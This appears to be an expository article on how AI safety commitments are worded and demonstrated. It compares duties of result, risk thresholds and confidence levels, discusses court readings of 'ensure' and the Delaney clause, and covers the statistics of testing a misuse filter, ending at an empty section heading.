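# Guarantees and Confidence Levels in AI Safety Commitments

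## What a safety commitment promises, and in what form

A safety commitment is an organisation's promise, or its legal duty, to prevent some harm or keep the chance of that harm low. Aircraft makers and drug companies have had such duties for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence took on safety commitments more recently, first in their own policies and later also under statutes. A developer may promise that a harm will not happen, that its probability is below some figure, that tests have shown with 95% confidence that the probability is below that figure, or only that staff will follow a written procedure. The same product can meet one of these promises and break another, so when something goes wrong, whether the developer has broken its commitment depends largely on the wording.

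### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most AI commitments about severe harm appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies AI developers publish for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, published the first one on 19 September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. A week later METR, a research group then called ARC Evals that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop. It thought a good policy had five components: limits, protections, evaluation, a planned response if dangerous capabilities outran the protections, and accountability to outsiders.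 It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government. The signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu, agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. The number had more than doubled within that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Laws in California, New York and Illinois, covered in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), have since given the frameworks legal backing. California's statute requires a large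 developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

### The parts of a commitment

A safety commitment should have seven parts: the party it binds, the outcome, a qualifier, a threshold, the evidence, the required confidence, and a judge. The Seoul text, available in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is a good example, partly because it lacks one of them.

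Each company that signed the commitment promises to keep severe risks from its own models below the threshold it has defined as intolerable. Qualifiers such as "adequately" and "as appropriate" loosen this duty at several points. The companies set the threshold themselves, with input from "trusted actors" that include their home governments. The evidence consists of risk assessments throughout a model's life, which should include outside test results where appropriate. The commitment doesn't specify how confident a company must be that its model is below the threshold, so the company may base that judgment on strong evidence or on a hunch.

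Signatories are to proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so the company is again the judge. Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place. The next sentence commits signatories not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds, and it doesn't mention the company's own assessment. This difference was probably unintended, but a lawyer would quickly notice it. If a company honestly misjudges a model that no safeguard could make safe, and develops or deploys it, the company has complied with the clause about its assessment and breached the clause about the risk.

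Companies still commonly judge their own compliance. In its July 2026 review of the leading companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that their frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. These gaps affect three of the seven parts, namely the threshold, the evidence and the judge.

A safety commitment can set a threshold for risk or for capability. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, combining likelihood and severity of harm, that must not be exceeded. Aviation regulators, for example, set a maximum rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the AI industry's own safety body, describes risk thresholds as the most direct link to what society cares about but the hardest to apply, since frontier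 AI has little accident history and may fail in new ways. Developers therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which are stated model abilities that stand in for risk and trigger safeguards or a decision. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain them. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer calls the resulting promise an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays until they are.

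### Five promises about one filter

The "then" half of such a commitment must still specify what form its promise takes. For example, a company might screen requests to its chatbot with a misuse filter, software that reads each request and blocks those seeking help with biological weapons. The company could promise at least five things about this filter.

| Form | The promise | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
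| Duty of result | "We will ensure that no user gets help with a biological weapon from our model." | One user gets help. |
| Qualified duty | "We will take reasonable care to stop users from getting such help." | The company takes less care than a reasonable developer would. |
| Risk threshold | "At most 1 in 10,000 requests for such help will get past the filter." | The true failure rate is higher. |
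| Threshold with a confidence level | "Before release, we will show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 such requests get past the filter." | The company releases the model without test results that support the claim. |
| Procedural duty | "We will assess the filter, document the results and follow our own misuse policy." | The company skips a step or departs from its policy. |

Under a duty of result, the company is in breach whenever the stated outcome fails, however careful it was. This is the plain meaning of "ensure", though courts have not always read the word that way. The qualified duty and the procedural duty are both duties of conduct, which the company breaches only if it fails to make the required effort. They differ in how that effort is judged. "Reasonable care" is an outside standard that someone else applies afterwards. Under a procedural duty, the standard is the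 company's own written policy, so a developer with a weak policy can comply fully even though its filter fails, and a missing document can put a developer with a demanding policy in breach even if its filter has always worked.

A risk threshold explicitly allows some failures, with or without a confidence level. If people send a million forbidden requests, the promise allows about 100 to get past the filter. The chance of catastrophe per request is much smaller, because most people who get an answer will not go on to build a weapon. Read literally, a threshold without a confidence level is still a duty of result, but the result is a rate instead of a single event. The filter's true failure rate can only be estimated, and the threshold alone does not specify how good the estimate must be. Adding a confidence level specifies this and turns the promise into one about evidence, so whether the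 company meets it depends on the evidence it has on release day.

Real documents rarely use only one form. In METR's 2023 text, an illustrative developer *ensures* that users cannot get a model to help with bioweapons, which is a duty of result, but a parenthesis mentions methods that work "with very high reliability", which is a threshold without a number. In the Carnegie Endowment example, a determined actor must "reliably fail" to extract the advice, and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) must be "highly unlikely". One reader could take "reliably fail" to allow one success in 10,000 attempts and another could take it to allow one in a hundred, and both would be using the words correctly.

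### The chance of harm and the confidence in the estimate

The sentence about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence contains two different probabilities, which people often confuse. The 1 in 10,000 is the estimated chance that a forbidden request gets past the filter, and the 95% describes how far to trust that estimate. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) use the statistical terms *aleatoric* for uncertainty due to the randomness of the event itself and *epistemic* for uncertainty due to gaps in knowledge about it. More testing reduces the epistemic uncertainty but doesn't change how often forbidden requests get past the filter.

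In an invented example, testers send 20,000 forbidden requests to filter A and one gets through. They send 200,000 to filter B and ten get through. The best estimate for both filters is 1 in 20,000, half the promised maximum of 1 in 10,000. The 95% upper confidence bound, a limit calculated from the test data by a method that is right in 95% of cases, is about 2.4 in 10,000 for filter A and about 0.85 in 10,000 for filter B. A company that had promised only the threshold could release either filter if it relied on the best estimate, but one that had promised 95% confidence could release only filter B. Filter A may be just as good, but its test data don't yet show with 95% confidence that it meets the threshold.

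The bound also removes an incentive to collect little data. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if a developer may equate probability with observed frequency, a harm it has never observed has probability zero, so the easiest way to get a low risk estimate is to test little. They call this kind of convenient choice "risk hacking". A hundred tests without a failure give an estimated failure rate of zero, but the 95% upper bound from those tests is about 3%, some 300 times the promised limit of 1 in 10,000. Bringing the bound down to that limit takes around 30,000 tests without a failure. An upper bound deliberately overestimates the risk. A developer might prefer a lower bound, which underestimates the risk, so as to avoid regulation.

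Someone must define the event before either probability means anything. A bound of "at most 1 in 10,000" promises very little without a unit, such as per interaction or per year. Gasiola and colleagues show that the same system can look low-risk per interaction and high-risk per year. If each forbidden request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. After 100,000 attempts it is above 99.99%.

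The word "confidence" can also mislead. The UN's climate panel, which needed common terms for hundreds of authors, uses two separate scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines *likelihood* as a probability ("very unlikely" means 0 to 10%) and *confidence* as a verbal grade, from very low to very high, for the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. The note distinguishes this sense of confidence from statistical confidence, and allows authors to attach a likelihood to an event only where confidence is high or very high.

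AI developers could use the same separation, because a 95% bound covers random sampling error in testing and little else. It holds only if the test requests resemble what real attackers will send. If the testers wrote plain questions and the attackers use elaborate jailbreaks (patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules), the conclusion can be worthless even when the arithmetic is correct. A statement could then carry 95% statistical confidence and deserve "low confidence" on the climate panel's scale. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) borrows a similar idea from risk research, which is to give the probability as a range, say 25% to 50% instead of 40%, and report the strength of the knowledge behind it.

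According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of the AI safety benchmarks it surveyed rely mainly or wholly on pass-fail rates, and benchmarks typically give a single figure without a confidence interval. The gaps in knowledge are especially large for the most advanced systems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes these gaps to a lack of historical data and very incomplete analysis of AI risk, and predicts that they will persist as long as developers build models as they do now.

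### Where the yes-or-no decision goes

A risk threshold relies on a graded measure, but a company must still either release the model or hold it back. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe, gives a simple example in which an organisation sets its risk threshold at 0.25, estimates its system's risk score at 0.18, and accepts the system for deployment. It would have refused if the estimate had been 0.26. This limit is as strict as the one in "no user gets help", but it applies to the estimated risk, whereas a duty of result applies to the actual outcome.

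This changes what people argue about afterwards. A single transcript of a user receiving weapons advice is enough to prove a breach of the duty of result. The same transcript proves very little under the threshold, which allows for some failures, so people argue instead about the test set, the unit, the choice of bound and the assumptions behind a score like 0.18. The company usually knows far more about all of these than anyone else. But the threshold lets an outsider with access to the tests find a breach before release, when no one has been hurt, whereas a duty of result gives that outsider nothing to check until the filter fails.

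### Some legal terms

A commitment is *enforceable* if someone with authority, usually a court or a regulator, can make the company keep it or penalise the company for breaking it. The Seoul commitments are voluntary and contain no penalty. California's law requires a company to follow its own framework, so the state can enforce whatever the company chose to write.

The *burden of proof* determines which side must prove a point and therefore loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the filter's logs are gone and nobody can establish how a user got an answer. The company wins if the regulator has to prove a breach, but loses if the company has to prove that it complied.

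The *standard of proof* is how convinced the decision-maker must be. In the English-speaking world, it is "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal cases. It is separate from the 95% in the company's promise. A civil judge decides whether it is more likely than not that the company had test results supporting the 95% claim, without lowering the 95% itself.

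*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, where the failure harms someone owed that care. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Strict liability resembles the duty of result, but it depends on harm rather than on a broken promise. If a user gets a pathogen recipe past the filter and the police arrest him before he opens it, the company has broken its promise that no user would get help, but there may be no victim to compensate. Where a legislature or court has imposed strict liability, it applies whatever the company promised, even if the company did better than its promised 1 in 10,000.

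## How courts read "ensure" and duties of zero risk

Whether a court treats "ensure" as a duty of result depends largely on the words around it and on who controls the outcome.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

British employers have had a qualified version of the duty since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Under section 2(1), they must "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable", that their staff are safe and well at work, and failing to do so is a crime. The Court of Appeal had already explained the qualifier in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case that a miner's widow brought in the 1940s.

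The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), this duty was absolute, and an owner in breach could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. Under Lord Justice Asquith's test, the owner weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. He escapes liability only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

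Because the disproportion must be gross, an owner may have to spend more on a precaution than the harm it averts is worth. Suppose roof props would cost £300,000 and avert harm that a court values at £200,000. The props would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under *Edwards* the owner probably has to install them, because a ratio of 1.5 to 1 is hardly gross. Asquith gave no ratio, so the exact limit of the duty is uncertain. The owner also has to prove the disproportion, and section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the same burden on employers in criminal cases.

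An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that no user gets help with a biological weapon. One harmful answer would not be conclusive proof of a breach, but the developer would have to show that a precaution such as a second filter would have cost far more than the risk justified.

### The Commission's case against the qualifier

The European Commission thought the British qualifier was unlawful. Directive 89/391, a 1989 European law on workplace safety, gives employers "a duty to ensure the safety and health of workers" in every aspect of their work, and that sentence contains no exception for what is impracticable. The Commission first complained to the United Kingdom in 1997 and sued in 2005. The European Court of Justice decided the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007).

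The Commission argued that an employer was responsible for the consequences of anything that harmed workers, however careful the employer had been, though it didn't claim that employers had to provide an absolutely safe workplace. The only exception it accepted was Article 5(4), which lets member states relieve employers of responsibility for unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, and for exceptional events whose consequences no amount of due care could have avoided. That exception is much narrower than one based on gross disproportion. The Commission also relied on the drafting history, since some earlier directives had contained "reasonably practicable" and the negotiators of this one had rejected a British and Irish request to include it. The directive's preamble says that safety at work "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations", whereas the British test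 takes cost into account.

The United Kingdom replied that the duty, although written in absolute terms, was a general duty to provide a safe workplace, not a duty of result. In its view, the duty's content came from the directive's more detailed articles, which require employers to assess risks, combat them at source and train their staff, and the directive left member states to decide who should pay or face punishment after an accident. The British government also argued that its own system was strict, because employers were automatically guilty unless they proved the defence, and the courts ignored an employer's financial position when applying it. It added that criminal penalties deterred employers better than damages, which employers can insure against.

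On liability, the Court sided with the United Kingdom. It held that the sentence containing "ensure" sets out a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, so it could not by itself make employers liable without fault. The drafting history didn't support the Commission either. According to minutes from 1989, the qualifier was suggested because courts in common-law countries have to interpret statutes literally, and an absolute duty would have caused problems there. The negotiators' rejection of the qualifier therefore doesn't prove that they wanted liability without fault. The Court also did not accept that Article 5(4), by listing some excuses, ruled out all others.

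The Commission could still have won by showing that the qualifier weakened the duty itself, regardless of who was responsible after an accident. It called the duty absolute, but accepted that employers need not achieve zero risk and might even find some risks too small to need any precautions. After these concessions, "absolute" could only mean that the employer would be responsible if an accident happened, which the Court had just rejected. The Commission had to prove the infringement without relying on any presumption. Because it had not clearly explained what the duty required, the Court dismissed the action.

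The judgment therefore leaves open how much an employer must do to "ensure" safety. The Court did not hold that reasonable practicability is the correct measure, and it did not reach Britain's fallback argument that the qualifier matched Article 5(4) exactly. British law survived, but the Court found only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, although the announcement from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), says that the Court "upheld" the phrase. The stakes were high because the directive potentially governed the whole of UK health and safety law, as the Law Society of Scotland's *The oracle has spoken* explains. Someone interpreting "ensure" in a later European law, such as the EU AI Act, can take little more from the case than that the word alone need not create liability without fault.

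### Ensuring what someone else does

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave a more direct answer in its 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*. A private company can mine the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, only if a state sponsors it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the sponsoring state a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. The Chamber had to decide whether the state is in breach whenever the company is.

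The Chamber decided that the state is not. The state's obligation is "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" to make the company comply, which the Chamber classified as an obligation of conduct and of "due diligence". One reason was that the Chamber thought it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company, though it also thought it unsatisfactory to excuse the state just because the company's acts are not its own. The French and Spanish texts of the Convention use *veiller à* and *velar*, which are closer to "watch over" than to "guarantee". The Convention also exempts a state from liability for damage caused by its contractor if the state has adopted laws and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance.

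A duty of conduct can still be demanding. The Chamber said that riskier activities require more diligence, so a state must do more about a company extracting minerals than about one that is only prospecting. Measures can also become inadequate as knowledge improves. States also have direct obligations, such as applying a precautionary approach and seeing that environmental impact assessments take place. The disadvantage is that the content of due diligence is hard to describe precisely, as the Chamber admitted. A commentary published by the American Society of International Law nevertheless called this possibly the strongest part of the opinion from an environmental point of view.

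ITLOS has kept to this reading. According to vLex's *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC*, it treated a state's duty to ensure that fishing vessels under its flag obey the rules as a duty of due diligence. The University of Auckland's *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea Advisory Opinion* reports that the tribunal again found a duty of conduct in 2024, this time on climate change.

The Chamber's reasoning applies only partly to AI developers. A developer doesn't control what its users attempt, much as a sponsoring state doesn't run the mining company, so a promise to "ensure that users do no harm" is open to the same lenient reading. But the argument about answering for somebody else mostly doesn't apply to a promise that the developer's own filter will block certain requests, because the developer built the filter and decides when to release it. Most company policies also lack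 anything like the Convention's express exemption.

### The Delaney clause, read literally

In 1989 Europe's negotiators discussed how courts might apply an absolute duty if they read it literally. Three years later an American appeals court read one that way: the Delaney clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958. The clause forbids regulators to treat a food additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer" in people or animals. It doesn't mention dose or probability, so once an appropriate test has shown that an additive causes cancer in rats, regulators can't treat it as safe, however little of it people eat.

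This was a sensible response to what scientists knew in 1958. The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) recounts that witnesses told Congress no available technique could determine a safe level for a carcinogen, so the law should prohibit all carcinogens. Delaney wanted the door to carcinogens in food "slammed shut and locked" after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide.

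The Delaney clause never barred all carcinogenic pesticide residues from food. As Turner (1998) explains in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, a different section of the law covered pesticides on raw crops and let regulators weigh their benefits against their risks. If a residue was legal on raw apples, the same concentration was legal in apple sauce, even if the pesticide was a carcinogen. The clause applied when processing raised the concentration above the limit for the raw crop.

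Measurement then improved, and by 1991 chemists could detect some substances at parts per trillion, according to an FDA speech (1991). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the limits for pesticides, had approved a number of products, mistakenly believing that they left no residue or didn't cause cancer. Better tests found tumours in laboratory animals and traces in food, according to Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*. The pesticides were no more dangerous than before, but the clause now prohibited them. It also blocked newer pesticides that seemed safer and often left smaller residues than the products they would have replaced, because these too showed up as possible carcinogens. The older products stayed on the market, since the EPA could cancel them only by proving an "unreasonable risk".

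The EPA tried to solve this in 1988 by reading an exception into the clause for *de minimis* risks, meaning those too small to matter, and so kept its approvals for four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) that it had found to be carcinogens. The Ninth Circuit set the decision aside in *Les v. Reilly*. The court called the wording "clear and mandatory", the EPA admitted that regulators had enforced it literally for thirty years, and another appeals court had already rejected a *de minimis* exception to the matching clause on colour additives in 1987.

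The EPA's best argument was that, in practice, strict enforcement could ban one pesticide while a more carcinogenic one stayed legal because the other didn't become concentrated in processing. The judges didn't dispute this, and even cited a legal scholar who had called the clause "imprudent", but they didn't think it was their job to fix it: "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

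People disagreed about how much damage the ruling would do. *Resources* later wrote that strawberries had been due to become rare, seasonal and very expensive. Fresh fruit was at risk because the EPA had a separate policy, described by congressional auditors at GAO, of cancelling a pesticide's approval for raw food whenever it could not be approved for processed food. But the day after the ruling, a California Farm Bureau spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers in the state didn't use the four chemicals widely on crops for processing and could probably find alternatives. He said they were more nervous about which pesticides might be next.

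### From no cancer to one in a million

Congress changed the law in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed the House 417 to 0. The act left the text of the Delaney clause alone but removed pesticide residues from the legal definition of "food additive", so the clause no longer applied to them. Residues on raw and processed food now had to be "safe", meaning there is a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result from total exposure to them. Regulators already applied this standard to food additives alongside the Delaney ban, as the National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* noted in 1987.

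The phrase "reasonable certainty" doesn't set a numerical limit, but a report by the U.S. House Commerce Committee explained how it expected the EPA to set limits. For a harm with an identifiable safe dose, the EPA should take the highest dose that had no observable effect on animals and divide it by 100. For cancer and other harms with no identifiable safe dose, it should estimate the added lifetime risk using conservative assumptions and accept the residue only if that risk is "negligible". The EPA already treated a risk of one in a million as negligible, and the committee expected it to continue doing so. If the EPA adopted a different reading, it should have to show that the new one protected the public equally well.

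In this calculation, the EPA worked out cancer risk with a potency factor called "Q star", a 95% upper confidence limit on how steeply risk rises with dose. The statute's standard is reasonable certainty, which the committee report turns into a risk threshold of one in a million. The statistical confidence level is in the toxicologists' formula, where few members of the public would look for it.

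If 250 million people ate a pesticide at the one-in-a-million limit all their lives, the threshold would permit about 250 cases of cancer, or three or four a year. The true number should be lower, because the estimate is deliberately pessimistic. The Act also allows a higher risk where a pesticide prevents a greater danger to health or a significant disruption of the food supply. The annual risk may then be up to ten times the normal limit, but the lifetime risk may be only twice the normal limit. If the normal lifetime limit is spread evenly over 70 years, a person who stayed at the normal level in other years could spend less than eight years at the tenfold level before reaching the lifetime cap. *Resources* doubted that anyone would use this exception much, because data on what people eat are rarely precise enough to make such fine distinctions.

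Supporters could point to gains. The old law had let regulators weigh economic benefits against health for most foods, and the new one replaced this with a single health standard, as the Environmental Working Group stressed in *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*. The new law also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children unless data showed that they didn't need it, although the science behind this was weak, according to *Resources*. Farmers kept chemicals that they had been about to lose. Aidala (2026), who writes for a law firm that advises chemical companies, says in *Happy 30-Year Anniversary FQPA!* that the Act has "aged relatively well", though some of its directives remain unfinished.

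Turner reports that Food and Water, a Vermont campaign group that opposed the change, said 35 pesticides on the verge of a ban would now stay in use, and that "'No Cancer' is always a better rallying cry than 'A Little Bit of Cancer.'" The group also called the old Delaney clause a concrete tool for citizens, and *Les v. Reilly* supports that description. The petitioners won by showing that the EPA had itself found the four pesticides to be carcinogens. To show that a residue exceeds a one-in-a-million risk, they would have needed a dose-response model and estimates of what people eat, and would have had to argue about every assumption. Turner asked whether regulators could measure so small a risk, or the combined effect of several residues in one diet. The Delaney clause had deliberately given regulators no discretion to weigh the size of a risk, whereas in the Benzene case of 1980 the Supreme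 Court required a regulator to show a significant risk before tightening a limit.

The clause still applies to colour additives and to other food additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 "as a matter of law", because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. It explained that the mechanism doesn't occur in humans and that the available science doesn't support claims of a risk to people. In November 2026 it applied the clause to methylene chloride in the inks that mark fruit and vegetables, as reported in Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026). Environmental and health groups had petitioned for the ban. Under the clause, it was enough that the chemical causes cancer in laboratory animals, so the FDA didn't have to estimate the risk to people from eating the marked produce.

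## How a guarantee or a failure probability is demonstrated

Under the Delaney clause, one sound animal study was enough to show that an additive violated the rule. Showing that a product meets a safety commitment is harder. No number of refusals proves that no user will ever get help with a biological weapon, since the next request might succeed. A developer could establish such a claim before release only with a proof that covers every possible request. Testing can support a claim about a failure rate, but only if the developer can run enough tests and they resemble real use.

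### Proofs about a model of the world

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers already use it to show that a robot will probably avoid collisions, or that a drone's controller will keep it inside a safe region. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the idea to advanced AI. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

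For a delivery drone, the specification might be that it never comes within five metres of a person. The world model would include the physics of flight, a maximum wind speed and how fast people can run. The verifier would have to prove that the controller keeps the drone far enough away in every situation the model allows. If a gust exceeds the maximum, the drone may hit someone even though the proof is correct.

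The definition of "guaranteed" allows for some risk. It covers a proof that the system always complies with its specification, a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, and even an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as computing power grows. The specification is supposed to encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. A system with a proven one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing some harm could therefore count as guaranteed safe, although its developer would have promised only that the risk stays below a threshold.

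A proof that an AI system is safe relies on a specification and a world model that nobody has proved. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made this point about software in general, noting that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real product may differ. The problem is worse for a chatbot than for a drone because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. A rule against harmful advice therefore needs a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would avoid that need, but it would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

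One of their three replies is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a proof that the system is safe within the model supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n* that it is safe in reality. This is correct, but the result can be weak. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and there are 10,000 steps, the lower bound is about 37%. Someone also has to estimate ε, presumably by observing how often the model's predictions fail, so the guarantee relies partly on the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on.

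Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model could be inside a network that no one can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest that the model instead list a set of things people might do, and that the verifier prove safety for all of them. For a misuse filter, the set would have to include every way of phrasing a forbidden request, and it is hard to see what anyone could then prove.

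The more convincing reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down. A regulator can dispute a stated maximum wind speed more easily than an assumption hidden in the choice of test cases. Dalrymple and colleagues also expected automated theorem proving to reduce the work of verification, and AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems. That helps with the verifier, but it doesn't show whether the specification and the world model are right. For now the approach suits narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, and the developer of a general chatbot has to rely mostly on tests.

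### Counting trials without a failure

The simplest statistical test is to run many trials and see no failures. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A developer who wants confidence *c* that the failure rate is below *p* needs enough trials that a system with failure rate *p* would pass by luck at most 1 − c of the time. So (1 − p)^n must be no more than 1 − c, which gives

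n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For the misuse filter, one trial is one forbidden request, and a failure is a request that gets past.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

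The number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate a failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by that rate. Raising the confidence to 99% requires about 50% more trials, while demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many.

One failure changes the calculation. The developer must now allow for systems with failure rate *p* that would produce either no failures or one, so the confidence falls to

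c = 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1).

If one of the 29,956 requests gets through, the 95% upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the filter misses its target. A developer who had planned from the start to tolerate one failure would have needed about 47,400 trials.

A commitment with a confidence level should also require the developer to fix the number of trials and the permitted failures beforehand. If the developer starts with the shorter test and extends it to 47,400 trials only when a failure turns up, the filter has two chances to pass. A filter whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 passes the short test 5% of the time and the extended one another 2.6%, so the real confidence is about 92% rather than the stated 95%.

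The zero-failure test also often rejects products that meet the promised rate. A filter that lets through 1 request in 20,000, half the promised maximum, will fail the 29,956-trial test about 78% of the time. A filter needs a true failure rate of around 1 in 284,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. A developer who promises 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore has to build a filter that fails considerably less often than that, or run a longer test that allows some failures.

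### What life-critical software engineers found

Testing thirty thousand requests is manageable, since it takes a little over eight hours at one request per second. Much rarer failures are harder to test for, as aerospace engineers found when they tried to show that flight software met targets of around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

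They also examined whether developers could extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as they fix its bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Each bug is rarer than the one before, so finding the last few takes most of the time.

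Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. They considered an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program and has seen it run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the observer should put the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. For the same chance of a further billion hours, the observer must already have seen the program run for a billion hours without failing.

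Prior knowledge can help, but it has to be very strong. In one example, an observer who wants to claim a million hours of reliable operation after a thousand hours of testing must practically believe the claim before the test begins. A good track record won't justify that belief, because even if a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. Independently written versions of a program can be used to check each other, but experiments found that they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

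*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the 100-car fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Rarer failures take more miles to measure, so safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could show that the cars do no worse on injuries.

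Ashmore, of a British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, even if it is impractical in others. He thought that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He judged risks by whether they are as low as reasonably practicable. This test is close to the British employer's duty, so it could matter to a court if a company could have obtained a reliability figure but didn't.

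AI developers have a large advantage over aircraft makers because they can run tests much faster. Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes feasible when a system handles few inputs in real use and testers can run them much faster. A system that receives one input a month, tested at ten inputs per second, would need 16 days to reach the same target. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a language model at once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary use at billions of queries a day, so three billion trials are roughly a day's traffic. A large company could probably afford the computation, but it would struggle to find three billion realistic forbidden requests and grade the answers.

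### Why doubt about the evidence caps the claim

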